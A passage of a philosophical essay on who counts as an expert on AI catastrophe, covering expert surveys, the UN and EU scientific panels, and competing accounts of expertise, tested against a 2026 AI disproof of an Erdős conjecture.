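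More recent results from the Forecasting Research Institute show the groups much closer together, though on different questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of the institute's standing panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Asked how likely AI was to matter as much by 2040 as the rise of humans did, experts gave an average of 11 per cent and superforecasters 8.5 per cent. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts had.

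These questions are about how important AI will be, and something as important as the rise of humans might be very good or very bad. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public. These answers don't give a probability of extinction, and someone who expects a good outcome may still think there is a serious chance of a terrible one.

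The panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median estimate was 80 per cent among both experts and superforecasters, and the median date, if it happens, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition refers to measurable things, such as outperforming strong professionals at a limited cost, but a majority of the panel decides whether an AI system has met it. The panellists therefore judge whether their own forecasts were right, and a panel chosen by another rule might date the arrival of general intelligence to a different year.

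If the leaders of AI companies were chosen as the experts, the forecasts would differ again. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. They also found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

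*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports much higher numbers than any of these groups might lead one to expect. The study consulted 272 people who had spent two years in a relevant role or made three research contributions, and who identified their own areas of expertise. Participants rated 24 risks in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Assuming no new precautions, they put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 per cent on average.

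But "catastrophic" in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A failure of financial software could meet the second condition without killing anyone. Comparing the figure with the 5 per cent median for extinction therefore doesn't show that the newer experts were four times as worried. Saeri and colleagues say that their numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

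### Official panels

Governments and international organisations have to name their experts individually, and two of them have recently published their selection criteria. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied for 40 places. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders, with at most two members of any nationality. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

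Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2. The United States voted against because it thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian-nominated member's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The British representative said that the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigour. The vote gave the members what Giubilini and colleagues call external legitimization, but it did not test their knowledge, which the delegates could not have assessed.

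The European Union has a separate panel of 60, which advises on enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Several of these areas bear directly on catastrophe, including loss of control, deceptive behaviour by models and self-replication, but a candidate could meet this last requirement just by knowing how to measure the computing power used in training.

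More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), which employs one of the successful candidates. The European Commission aimed for one to three members from each EU country, and preferred the under-represented gender when candidates were equally qualified. Such rules make sense for a body that advises 27 countries, but nationality has no bearing on whether someone is right about AI. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and most of the members work in universities. On 9 October 2026 the members held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

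This panel's opinion can have legal effects. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a simple majority of members can issue an alert that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model. For this purpose the 60 members are the experts, as they would be on Reiner Grundmann's relational account. But their task is to find identifiable risks in particular models, and someone could do that well without being able to say whether AI will lead to catastrophe.

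The official panels and the surveys also draw on some of the same people. Bengio belongs to both panels and is a named respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Moës and at least two other members of the EU panel co-wrote Saeri and colleagues' study, and many of its co-authors also took part in it. So when a new panel agrees with an earlier survey, some of the agreement may come from the same people repeating their views.

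### Who pays the experts

One of Turner's five kinds of expert is paid by interested parties who want the public to accept certain opinions. Critics could put safety researchers in this category, since many depend on fellowships and charities whose founders already believe that AI is dangerous. They could also include AI company staff, since their employers have an interest in persuading the public that their products are safe. In Field's survey, safety researchers were on average the most worried and people in industry the least, which fits both suspicions.

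But Turner's description fits only if the funder is paying for the opinion. A company usually pays an engineer to build things, and a fellowship may choose people who were worried before they received any money. In both cases the funding may have selected people for their opinions without changing those opinions. A donor who supports only researchers who reach the desired conclusion, or a company that employs someone to reassure legislators, is closer to what Turner described.

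It is also hard to say which opinion serves a company's interests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, which seems unlikely to reassure customers. Bareis and colleagues argue that alarming claims about AI's power attract attention, political influence and investment. They may be right, but if a company gains from both alarm and reassurance, its interests don't help us predict which it will choose, so they give us little reason to discount one more than the other.

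The EU's rules bar anyone employed by, or under contract to, a provider of AI systems from sitting on the panel, but a candidate whose research depends on a charity concerned about extinction only has to declare the grant. The difference makes sense because the panel helps enforce the law against those providers. Both sources of money are relevant to judging whether the panel leans one way on catastrophe, and the declarations of interest are public.

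### One question under four rules

Most of these studies asked different questions, so we can't attribute the differences in their results to the selection rule alone. An older poll allows a better comparison. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent four groups the same questionnaire, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when there would be an even chance of a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked respondents to assume such a machine would exist and give the probability that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

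| How people entered the group | Replies | Median year for an even chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attended conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
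| Ranked among the 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The groups' median dates were within ten years of one another, but the highest mean probability of catastrophe was four times the lowest. Müller and Bostrom also give a combined figure of 18 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the conferences, which supplied two-thirds of the replies. If each group had counted equally, the average would have been 14 per cent. The samples are small, and the people at the conferences knew the organisers, who ran the poll. Still, someone who consulted only the most-cited authors would have got a very different "expert view" from someone who consulted only the second group.

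Müller and Bostrom contrast two "theoretical" groups with two "technical" ones, but they also report that the vast majority of people at the general-intelligence conferences did technical work. A better explanation may be that the first two groups had chosen to attend events about the nature and future of AI, while the other two had qualified through ordinary professional success. Consistent with this, Grace and colleagues noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a discussion of the subject at Harvard put the risk at about 50 per cent before it began.

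People who study the question may discover that the danger is greater than they had thought, or the people who study it may be those who already feared it. Only the first would be a reason to give their opinions more weight. Telling the two apart would require recording people's opinions before they took up the subject and again after they had worked on it for some years, which none of these surveys did.

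The choice of rule also matters less than the disagreement among people who qualify under the same rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Bengio's estimate as 20 per cent and Dan Hendrycks's as more than 80 per cent. Both are named respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey. Yann LeCun, also a prominent AI researcher, puts the risk below 1 per cent. These figures don't all refer to the same outcome or period, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

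None of these rules selects people for having been right about AI catastrophe. Researchers need some success in making AI systems work to publish at a leading conference, which should rule out some basic mistakes about those systems. Only the superforecasters had to qualify by making accurate predictions, and those were about near-term events.

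## Is an expert someone who can help laypeople?

Governments appoint scientific panels to answer questions that officials can't. On the novice-oriented account, an expert is someone who is able to help laypeople in this way. An appointment gives someone the opportunity to help, but doesn't make them able to. An adviser may therefore not be an expert even if everyone consults them, and a newly qualified physician can be one before seeing any patients.

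The view that an expert is someone who can help laypeople fits many of the people we ordinarily call experts. Pongiglione (2026), in *Further Reflections on Epistemic Hubris*, points out that it makes sense to ask a physician about treatment even if the physician has never contributed to medical research. The view also explains why laypeople should care who the experts are, since laypeople want advisers who can help them.

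### What the concept is for

The main argument for the account starts by asking why people would need the concept of an expert. The philosopher Edward Craig used this method in a 1990 book on knowledge. Craig asked what the concept of knowledge does for people and what it would have to be like to do that, instead of looking for a definition that fits every example. As Uygun Tunç summarises the argument in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, people in an imaginary early society need true beliefs, cannot find out everything for themselves, and must tell good information from bad. They therefore need to pick out *good informants*, people who are reliable enough and open to communication, and whom others can recognise as such. Craig argued that the concept of knowledge grew out of the simpler concept of a good informant.

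Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, applies the method to experts in three steps. He begins by observing that people have more wants than they have time, energy and skill to satisfy, so they do better if they can draw on one another's abilities. Next he proposes that the concept of an expert serves to pick out people competent enough to help others reach their goals with less effort. He compares this with the concept of a car, which would be baffling if nobody had ever needed transport. Finally he asks what someone must be like to play this role, and builds a definition from the answer.

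This is a plausible explanation of why people have the concept of an expert, but it doesn't fully determine who counts as one. People build cars because they need transport, yet a car in a museum is still a car. Similarly, people could have begun to talk about experts because they needed help, even if some experts can't help anybody.

Eder and Brössel have a more general worry about defining experts by their social role. The legal scholars of ancient Rome, the gentleman researchers of the British Empire and today's economists had very different roles but shared superior knowledge and ability. A defender can answer that they could all help other people with difficult problems. But the more broadly we describe the role, the more people can fill it.

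### Three versions

David Coady's 2012 version is the simplest. Croce quotes his description of an expert as "someone laypeople can go to in order to receive accurate answers". To fill this role, a person needs to be significantly better informed about the subject than most people in the community.

In 2018 Goldman gave a more detailed definition, in which an expert in a domain has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, with a variety of problems or tasks in that domain that they could not manage alone. The expert can do so by imparting "distinctive knowledge or skills". Someone without clients can be an expert, because the definition requires only the capacity to help. A person who happens to know the answer to one question does not qualify, since that is not enough to help with a variety of problems, and neither does Kobe, the fake translator, who has no knowledge of Swahili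 to impart. Goldman still thought that experts have this capacity because they have more true beliefs than most people, so this definition adds to the truth-linked account.

Quast treats expertise as a relation between an expert, a client and a range of tasks. The expert must be better at the tasks than some relevant comparison group, and good enough to help clients reliably. The tasks must be difficult for the comparison group, and the expert must succeed through their own competence. An expert also has a special responsibility to provide this service.

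Under this definition, a swimming-pool cleaner can be an expert, and so can a chess grandmaster who teaches, but not one who only plays. Quast accepts this result and says that psychologists who call grandmasters experts are confusing expertise with competence. Most people would probably side with the psychologists. Goldman's definition does not rule out grandmasters who never teach, because they may still be able to help weaker players.

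### Emma and the faith healer

Coady doesn't think experts need to meet Goldman's minimum of true beliefs. Coady counts people who are much better informed than their community as experts, even if they know little "from a God's-eye point of view".

Croce tests this disagreement with the case of Emma, a young member of a closed community whose leader claims to heal the sick by spiritual powers. Emma reads an introductory medical textbook, watches the healer at work, and challenges him. She knows far too little medicine to meet any sensible minimum for expertise, but she knows more than her neighbours and could correct some of their mistakes. Croce concludes that if the purpose of experts is to help laypeople, then Emma is an expert on medicine in her community, and supporters of that account should side with Coady.

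This doesn't seem to follow, because knowing more than other people doesn't guarantee being able to help them. If a neighbour has appendicitis, Emma can correctly say that the healer's powers won't cure it, but she may not recognise the illness, and she certainly can't operate. Or suppose the textbook is 200 years old, so Emma has ten true beliefs about treatment and ninety false ones, while her neighbours have no true ones. She is the best-informed person in the community, but anyone who followed her advice would usually go wrong. Coady describes experts as people who give accurate answers, which Emma would rarely do.

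So the function itself seems to require some minimum. Quast sets one by requiring that an expert be good enough to help reliably. This has an advantage over Goldman's minimum because it depends on what clients need, so nobody has to decide what share of all medical truths an expert must know. With a modern textbook, Emma might meet Quast's condition for advice about washing wounds but not for advice about surgery.

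Doing better than most people is also a low standard when most people know almost nothing. Eder and Brössel note that an educated adult easily meets it in a population with many children. Few people have studied the arguments about AI catastrophe. Most of the machine-learning specialists in Field's survey had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so someone who had read one good introduction to the arguments would know more about that idea than they did. If being better informed than most people were enough, that reader would have a fair claim to be an expert on AI catastrophe.

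### Knowing without being able to explain

Croce thinks the novice-oriented account fails even with a suitable minimum, partly because someone can know a subject without being able to help others with it. A specialist may not see what a beginner finds confusing, or may give an answer that is too technical to follow or too simple to be useful. Helping people well takes further abilities, such as recognizing what they already know and asking questions that let them work things out for themselves.

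Croce's example is Shyler, a chemist who has made and published discoveries but has no social skills and deals with other people only as far as her job requires. She could not help a layperson understand chemistry, but her discoveries seem enough to make her an expert on it. Thomas Grundmann agrees that an expert may be completely unable to teach.

A defender might reply that the account requires only a capacity to help, and that people don't lose a capacity by not using it. This reply works for experts who are unwilling to help. A retired doctor who turns every visitor away could still treat them. But Shyler is unable to help. Even if she did her best to answer a layperson's question, the layperson would be no wiser. The defender could add that Shyler might learn to explain things. But in that sense of "capacity", a bright student who has not started chemistry already has the capacity to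 help people with it, because the student could learn it.

Quast gives unused capacities less weight than Goldman does. He says that Robinson Crusoe is probably not an expert at anything, however competent he is, because there is nobody on his island he could plausibly serve. According to Eder and Brössel, Watson judges a similar case the opposite way, holding that experts would remain experts even if all the laypeople in their domain died. Watson's judgement is more natural. If Crusoe were a botanist, he would know as much about plants after the shipwreck as before it, and he could answer a rescue party's questions as soon as it landed. It would be strange to say that the party's arrival had made him an expert.

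The distinction between having a capacity and using it also affects how we should judge dishonest experts. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel carefully designed whole experiments, including the hypotheses, predictions and measurements, but instead of running the experiments he invented the data. After the fraud came out in 2011, journals retracted 59 of his papers. Uygun Tunç defines a scientific expert as a reliable informant, someone who answers competently, honestly and completely when consulted. By this definition, Stapel failed as an expert as well as morally.

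This is close to Craig's account, since a liar is a bad informant. But Stapel could have run the experiments and reported what he found, so on Goldman's definition he was an expert who misused his ability. That seems the better description, because his skill helped make the fraud so hard to detect. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a scientist needs to know about both ability and honesty, and it is clearer to ask about them separately.

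Another possible defence of the account is that Shyler helps laypeople indirectly. A teacher could read her papers and explain the discoveries to a class, or a company could use the discoveries to make a medicine. *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints* (Croce, 2019) describes a physicist, nicknamed Ivory Tower, who refuses to discuss his work with laypeople. He still serves their needs, because he is developing cameras that would let rescue teams find people in dangerous terrain and let cars detect obstacles around a corner.

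Goldman's definition leaves some room for this defence. It refers to helping "others", who need not be laypeople, and Shyler imparts knowledge to other chemists by publishing a paper. Counting indirect help also wouldn't make the donor who paid for the laboratory an expert, since the donor has no chemical knowledge to impart. Croce objects that the defence stretches the account so far that it is unclear what specific ability Shyler shares with someone who teaches beginners.

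Suppose Shyler's discoveries concern a reaction with no practical use, and only a dozen chemists will ever read about it. She still seems just as much an expert. If helping those dozen chemists is enough, she is an expert because of her contribution to chemistry, not because she can help laypeople. The novice-oriented account is then effectively a research-oriented account.

In his discussion of Ivory Tower, Croce suggests using different words for the two abilities. People who can reliably provide a service in a domain, such as plumbers, doctors and scholars, have *domain-oriented* expertise. Teachers and science popularisers have *novice-oriented* expertise, the ability to help laypeople understand the domain. The distinction deals well with Shyler and Ivory Tower. It also means that someone can be an expert at explaining physics without being an expert on physics, as critics of the novice-oriented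 account have argued.

### Helping without being an expert

The account also seems to count people who know very little as experts. In one of Croce's examples, a grandmother, Loren, who has a vague grasp of basic zoology, explains to her grandson how fish breathe. In another, Croce's friend Yaos teaches him what she has just learned in a beginners' course in Portuguese. Each knows more than the person she is helping, which may be enough to make her an epistemic authority for that person, but neither is an expert. Eder and Brössel ask, more generally, whether anyone who knows something that others don't is able to help them.

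Loren could meet Goldman's requirement that an expert can help with a *variety* of problems, despite having answered only one question, because young children ask many questions about animals and a grandmother can answer a lot of them. Croce's aunt Renata also gives more than occasional help. She knows little about social networks beyond how to like and comment on Facebook posts, but she shows most people in a village in Liguria how to do this.

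A more promising defence is that the help must be hard to get. Quast imagines a man reading his wife a recipe for Bolognese sauce. He may read it better than she would, and reading it may be his job in the household, but he isn't an expert, because hardly anyone finds reading a recipe difficult. By this standard Loren isn't an expert either, since many adults could say roughly how fish breathe.

However, whether Loren counts as an expert depends on the comparison group, which Quast leaves to context. Explaining how fish breathe is easy for adults but impossible for Loren's grandson. If the group is the people who need help, Loren qualifies after all. The defender has to choose the group another way, for example by always comparing the helper with ordinary adults in the same society.

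Help can also be rare because few people are around to give it. If a Portuguese sailor falls ill in a remote village, Yaos may be the only person there who can ask him where it hurts. Her help would be valuable, but she would still be a beginner. The defender therefore needs to say that the help must take unusual ability, not just that it must be rare.

Even a rare ability to help laypeople doesn't make someone an expert, as another of Croce's cases shows. Brett has to pass a physiology exam in which a computer picks 100 multiple-choice questions from a list of 10,000 that all candidates have received. His brother Denny, a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory, learns the answers to all 10,000. During the exam, Brett sends him screenshots and Denny sends back the answers. Very few people could give this help, and Brett could not have passed without it. But Denny doesn't understand any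 of the answers, and he is not an expert on physiology.

Croce argues that supporters of the novice-oriented account should therefore require experts to understand the domain better than most people do, instead of requiring them to have more true beliefs about it. He uses "understanding" to mean a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together and why they matter. Requiring understanding excludes Denny, Loren and Yaos, whether or not experts must also be able to help laypeople. Adding that second condition excludes only Shyler, who ought to count as an expert.

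Ordinary help is still valuable. Pongiglione's mother gave her excellent advice about colds and flu, which was fine because her mother never claimed to know as much as a physician. Pongiglione concludes that people can properly share what they know if they are clear about its limits. That seems right, and it is a reason not to call everyone who gives worthwhile advice an expert.

### What counts as help?

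Thomas Grundmann reads "help" as a success term. Someone helps a layperson cognitively only if they succeed in passing on true beliefs or knowledge, just as a doctor cures a patient only if the patient gets well. On this reading, laypeople have an obvious reason to consult experts. An astrologer may answer every question and leave clients feeling much better, but false answers do not help them find out what will happen.

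If this is what help means, the novice-oriented account is no easier to apply to AI catastrophe than the truth-linked account. It looked more practical because clients can often see for themselves whether someone has helped them, as when a plumber fixes a leaking pipe. But if one adviser tells a minister that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and another says that it won't, the minister can't tell which of them has helped, and has no record of earlier answers by which to judge either adviser's ability to help.

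In *Expertise as a Form of Knowledge*, Fuller (2020) holds that dealings between an expert and a client succeed mainly if the client accepts that the expert has made a good-faith attempt to solve the problem. Whether the expert solves it, or the client only comes to understand it better, is secondary. This is partly right, because a surgeon can operate well and still lose the patient. A minister could also apply this test now.

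But an astrologer can make a good-faith attempt too. Fuller observes that some patients dying of cancer may be as satisfied with choosing homeopathy as others are with choosing chemotherapy. Their satisfaction is weak evidence about which treatment to choose. Fuller relies on other experts of the same kind to judge malpractice complaints. Surgeons have a profession that can do this, but people who give advice about AI catastrophe do not.

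Help might instead mean improving a layperson's understanding. An adviser who doesn't know whether AI will cause a catastrophe may still be able to explain why some researchers expect an AI system with almost any goal to resist being switched off, how sceptics reply, and what evidence would favour each side. People can check whether this has worked by asking the minister to restate the arguments and asking researchers on both sides whether the minister has understood them. This takes effort from the minister too, since being told the arguments is not enough to understand them.

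Quast mentions that an expert can also help by persuading a client to give up a hopeless aim, such as finding the Holy Grail or turning mercury into gold by alchemy. A minister who asks for the exact probability of human extinction may learn more from an adviser who explains why nobody has good grounds for a precise figure than from one who supplies a figure. An adviser can already support that explanation with evidence, such as the way survey answers change with the wording of the question.

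Whether this avoids the problem of unknown truth depends on what the minister comes to understand. Croce describes understanding as grasping how *true* pieces of information are related. If the domain is the future effects of AI, some advisers must have a badly mistaken picture of it, and nobody can yet show which ones. In the same way, a clear book about phrenology can help readers understand phrenology without helping them understand personality. But if the domain is the debate itself, people can already find out what each side has claimed and which assumptions its arguments depend on. Goldman calls these secondary questions.

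A minister could therefore find someone able to give this more modest kind of help before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen. The help would be real, although it would not tell the minister which side to believe. But if giving it were what made someone an expert on AI catastrophe, a journalist who explained both sides accurately and had no ideas of their own would be an expert, while a researcher who had found the decisive flaw in one side's argument would not be one if they could not explain it to anyone outside the field.

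## Is an expert someone who can advance a field's open questions?

The research-oriented account leads to the opposite verdict on the journalist and the researcher. Croce proposed it as a rival to Goldman's account, but he based it partly on Goldman's 2001 definition, which required an ability to answer new questions as well as a stock of true beliefs. Croce makes that ability the expert's function. On his account, someone is an expert in a domain if and only if they have the capacity to contribute to its *epistemic progress*, roughly progress in what people know and understand about it. He adds that an expert can do this "by offering true answers to the questions under dispute".

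This definition correctly counts Shyler, the chemist who makes discoveries but can't explain them to laypeople, as an expert. It also excludes the grandmother who explains how fish breathe, since she could not answer an open question in zoology.

### Understanding and the research virtues

Croce then asks what people need to advance a domain. A large stock of true beliefs is not enough, as the case of Denny and his 10,000 memorised exam answers shows. Denny's beliefs are true, and he has good grounds for them because they came from the examiners' own list, but he has no idea what physiologists are still trying to find out.

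Croce argues that memorising different facts wouldn't enable Denny to advance a field. In his algebra example, Denny also memorises facts about the field's methods. He can recite how algebraists prove theorems, but he still can't prove a new one, because he doesn't see how the facts fit together.

So on this account too, Croce requires experts to understand the domain better than most people do. He takes three dimensions of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin:

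- *Breadth* is the ability to fit a true belief into a more comprehensive set of beliefs about the domain.
- *Depth* is the number of propositions in a person's network of beliefs and of non-trivial inferences that connect them.
- *Significance* is the ability to appreciate why a belief matters, and not only that it is true.

Suppose Denny has memorised a list of facts, including that the kidneys release a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. A physiologist can relate this to the extra red cells of people who live at high altitude, can infer that kidney failure tends to cause anaemia, and sees that the hormone's function explains much more than its molecular weight does. Denny knows these things only if they are also on the list.

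Even someone with an excellent understanding of a field may be unable to advance it. In a case Croce credits to Coady, an outstanding scholar loses the ability to do research or take in new information after a car accident. Her memory is intact, so she still understands her field far better than most people, but she can no longer contribute to it. Healthy people can also understand a subject without being able to advance it. Coady holds that great understanding shows that someone has the abilities research requires. Croce replies that some people understand a subject through sheer talent, and may lack the curiosity to ask good questions about it or the perseverance to finish a difficult project.

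He therefore adds a set of research virtues: thoroughness, perseverance, courage, self-scrutiny, creativity, open-mindedness, curiosity and autonomy. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, or that understanding and these virtues together guarantee that someone can advance a field.

Croce's verdict on the injured scholar is hard to accept. The day after the accident, her colleagues would still have good reason to ask her about anything published before it. She seems better described as an expert whose knowledge will gradually go out of date.

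Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, raises a similar doubt about people who understand a subject well enough to teach it at a college but lack the will or creativity to contribute to it. She thinks the ability to contribute is sufficient for expertise but probably not necessary. She proposes instead that experts must be able to form justified beliefs about the subject without relying entirely on another expert's word. A pathologist, for example, must be able to examine tissue for signs of disease. This condition excludes Denny but includes the teacher and, while her knowledge is current, the injured scholar.

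Croce can answer part of this, because a teacher who lacks only the will to do research still has the capacity for it. But a teacher who isn't creative enough to do research lacks that capacity, so Croce would have to say that this person has only novice-oriented expertise.

### Grundmann's counterexamples

Thomas Grundmann argues that being able to advance a field is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise. In one of his cases, an expert can no longer speak or write after a stroke but still thinks clearly about the subject. In another, an expert logician writes proofs in a private notation that nobody else can read. Neither can contribute to their field's progress, but both seem to be experts.

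Croce could say that the stroke patient and the logician both have the capacity to contribute and lack only the means to use it. But supporters of the novice-oriented account could say the same about Shyler and helping laypeople, so Croce needs to explain the difference. One explanation is that the patient and the logician have already done all the intellectual work. If a device let the patient communicate, or somebody deciphered the logician's notebooks, the field would advance, and the new ideas would be the patient's or the logician's. A teacher who explains Shyler's discoveries to beginners has to add a sense of what beginners find hard, which Shyler lacks.

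This reply works, but it gives up part of the functional approach. Croce wanted to define experts by what they do for a community, but on this reading an expert may be unable to do anything for anyone. The definition now requires only an ability to find answers to open questions, which is much closer to Grundmann's own view that experts have superior evidence and reason well from it.

Grundmann's third case is an expert on the origin and quality of wine, who has no science to advance. But Grundmann has slightly changed Croce's definition, which refers to advancing a domain, not a *scientific discipline*. Wine is a domain with open questions, since people disagree about where a wine came from, but it is hard to say which answers count as progress. If identifying one more bottle is enough, then diagnosing one more patient should be enough too, and anyone who judges new cases well is advancing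 a domain. If it isn't, a superb taster who never changes how anyone judges wine is not an expert.

Croce could accept more than one kind of expertise, since his domain-oriented expertise already covers doctors and plumbers. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, defends a pluralist view of moral expertise, on which no single model covers every case. A similar pluralism would let the wine expert and the ordinary physician count as experts, but the research-oriented account would then define only one kind of expert.

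The last counterexample is mathematicians who have helped biology, psychology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in those fields. Croce might reply that these mathematicians lack the necessary understanding of biology. But he requires understanding because, he argues, nobody could advance a domain without it, and these mathematicians seem to have advanced biology without it.

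The clause about true answers gives him a better reply. Suppose a mathematician solves a type of equation and a biologist uses the solution to explain why a fish population collapses. The mathematician answered a question in mathematics, while the biologist answered the disputed question in biology. A mathematician who also worked out the explanation would probably need to understand fish populations well, and it would no longer be strange to call that mathematician an expert on them.

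### A machine that settles an open question

In 2026 an AI system did what Croce's functional definition describes. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Announcing the result, OpenAI (2026) explains that equally spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In a large grid with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 12 others exactly 5 units away, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes these distances 1. With the best choice of distance for each *n*, this method gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed *ε* above zero,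 the number of pairs is below *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Its proof gives arrangements of more and more points with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The proof replaces them with more complicated number systems. Will Sawin, one of nine mathematicians who comment on the proof in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, explains that people had missed this approach because any single such system gives about as many pairs as Erdős's grid, so they had no obvious reason to continue. The proof instead uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complex systems and projects the resulting high-dimensional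 arrangements onto the plane.

The answer is true. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives a 14,831-line version in the proof-checking language Lean that assumes only two earlier results. One true answer could be luck, and Melanie Matchett Wood points out in Alon and colleagues that the result leaves out the times AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. But this was not an isolated case, since Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that AI's greatest successes in mathematics were answers to problems posed by Erdős. On the functional definition alone, it is hard to deny that such a system is an expert in at least part of mathematics.

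It is less clear whether the model also meets the possession condition. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the necessary understanding and intellectual abilities. They were replying to people who wanted to treat systems as experts because they predict accurately, which a system can do without advancing anyone's open questions. The 2026 proof makes their position harder for Croce to adopt, because he holds that people can advance a domain only if they understand it well. If that is also true of machines, the proof is evidence that the model understands some mathematics. If the model understands nothing, then understanding isn't necessary for doing what experts do.

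Elgin's dimensions make the question more precise. The proof connects an elementary problem in geometry with a distant part of number theory, which suggests breadth, and its long chain of inferences holds together, which suggests depth. There is also some evidence about significance, since the published reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look" right after the thought that an apparent nuisance might be a source of counterexamples.

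There is reason for caution, because OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original output, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so outsiders can't see exactly how the model arrived at the idea. The model's argument was also more complicated than necessary, since a stronger theorem already in the literature would have simplified it. That is a weaker reason for caution, because human authors often overlook such things too.

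The model is at least very different from Denny, since its answer was not on any list. It also compares well with Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician whom Grundmann uses to argue that experts need no understanding. Grundmann takes understanding mathematics to require the ability to give proofs. The model gave a proof, while Ramanujan found correct solutions to many difficult problems without having proofs.

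The model also seems to have several of the research virtues, at least if these are simply dispositions that help someone solve new problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed, suggests in Alon and colleagues that AI systems can explore difficult constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed. Arul Shankar observes that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, although specialists widely believed none existed. We would call this behavior perseverance and open-mindedness in a person.

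The model's curiosity and autonomy are more doubtful. Daniel Litt contrasts mathematicians, who choose a few questions out of curiosity, with AI systems that work through lists of problems. OpenAI chose the list in this case, but a doctoral student can become an expert by solving a problem that a supervisor chose. Courage hardly applies, since the model had no career to risk. If Croce requires courage as a character trait, he excludes the model for a reason unrelated to how well it does mathematics.

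Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the categories of instrument and expert may overlap, so being an instrument, like a telescope, would not rule the model out as an expert. Ferrario and colleagues suggest instead that a person who uses an AI system well can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. Their account fits the later work on the proof fairly well, since mathematicians shortened and strengthened it. But the original proof was already valid, so it was not the hybrid that answered Erdős's question.

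### Progress without true answers

Nobody can yet check an answer to whether AI will cause a catastrophe, whereas mathematicians can check a proof soon after it is written. If experts must be able to give true answers to the question about AI, the research-oriented account is no easier to apply than Goldman's.

One reason to weaken the clause, unrelated to AI catastrophe, is that correct answers to open questions can advance a field by very different amounts. Thomas Bloom, in Alon and colleagues, gives "a moderated yes" when he asks whether the disproof taught us anything new about the problem. It showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than mathematicians had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. By contrast, Timothy Gowers mentions that the methods Larry Guth and Nets Katz used to solve a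 closely related problem about distances led to the solutions of many other problems.

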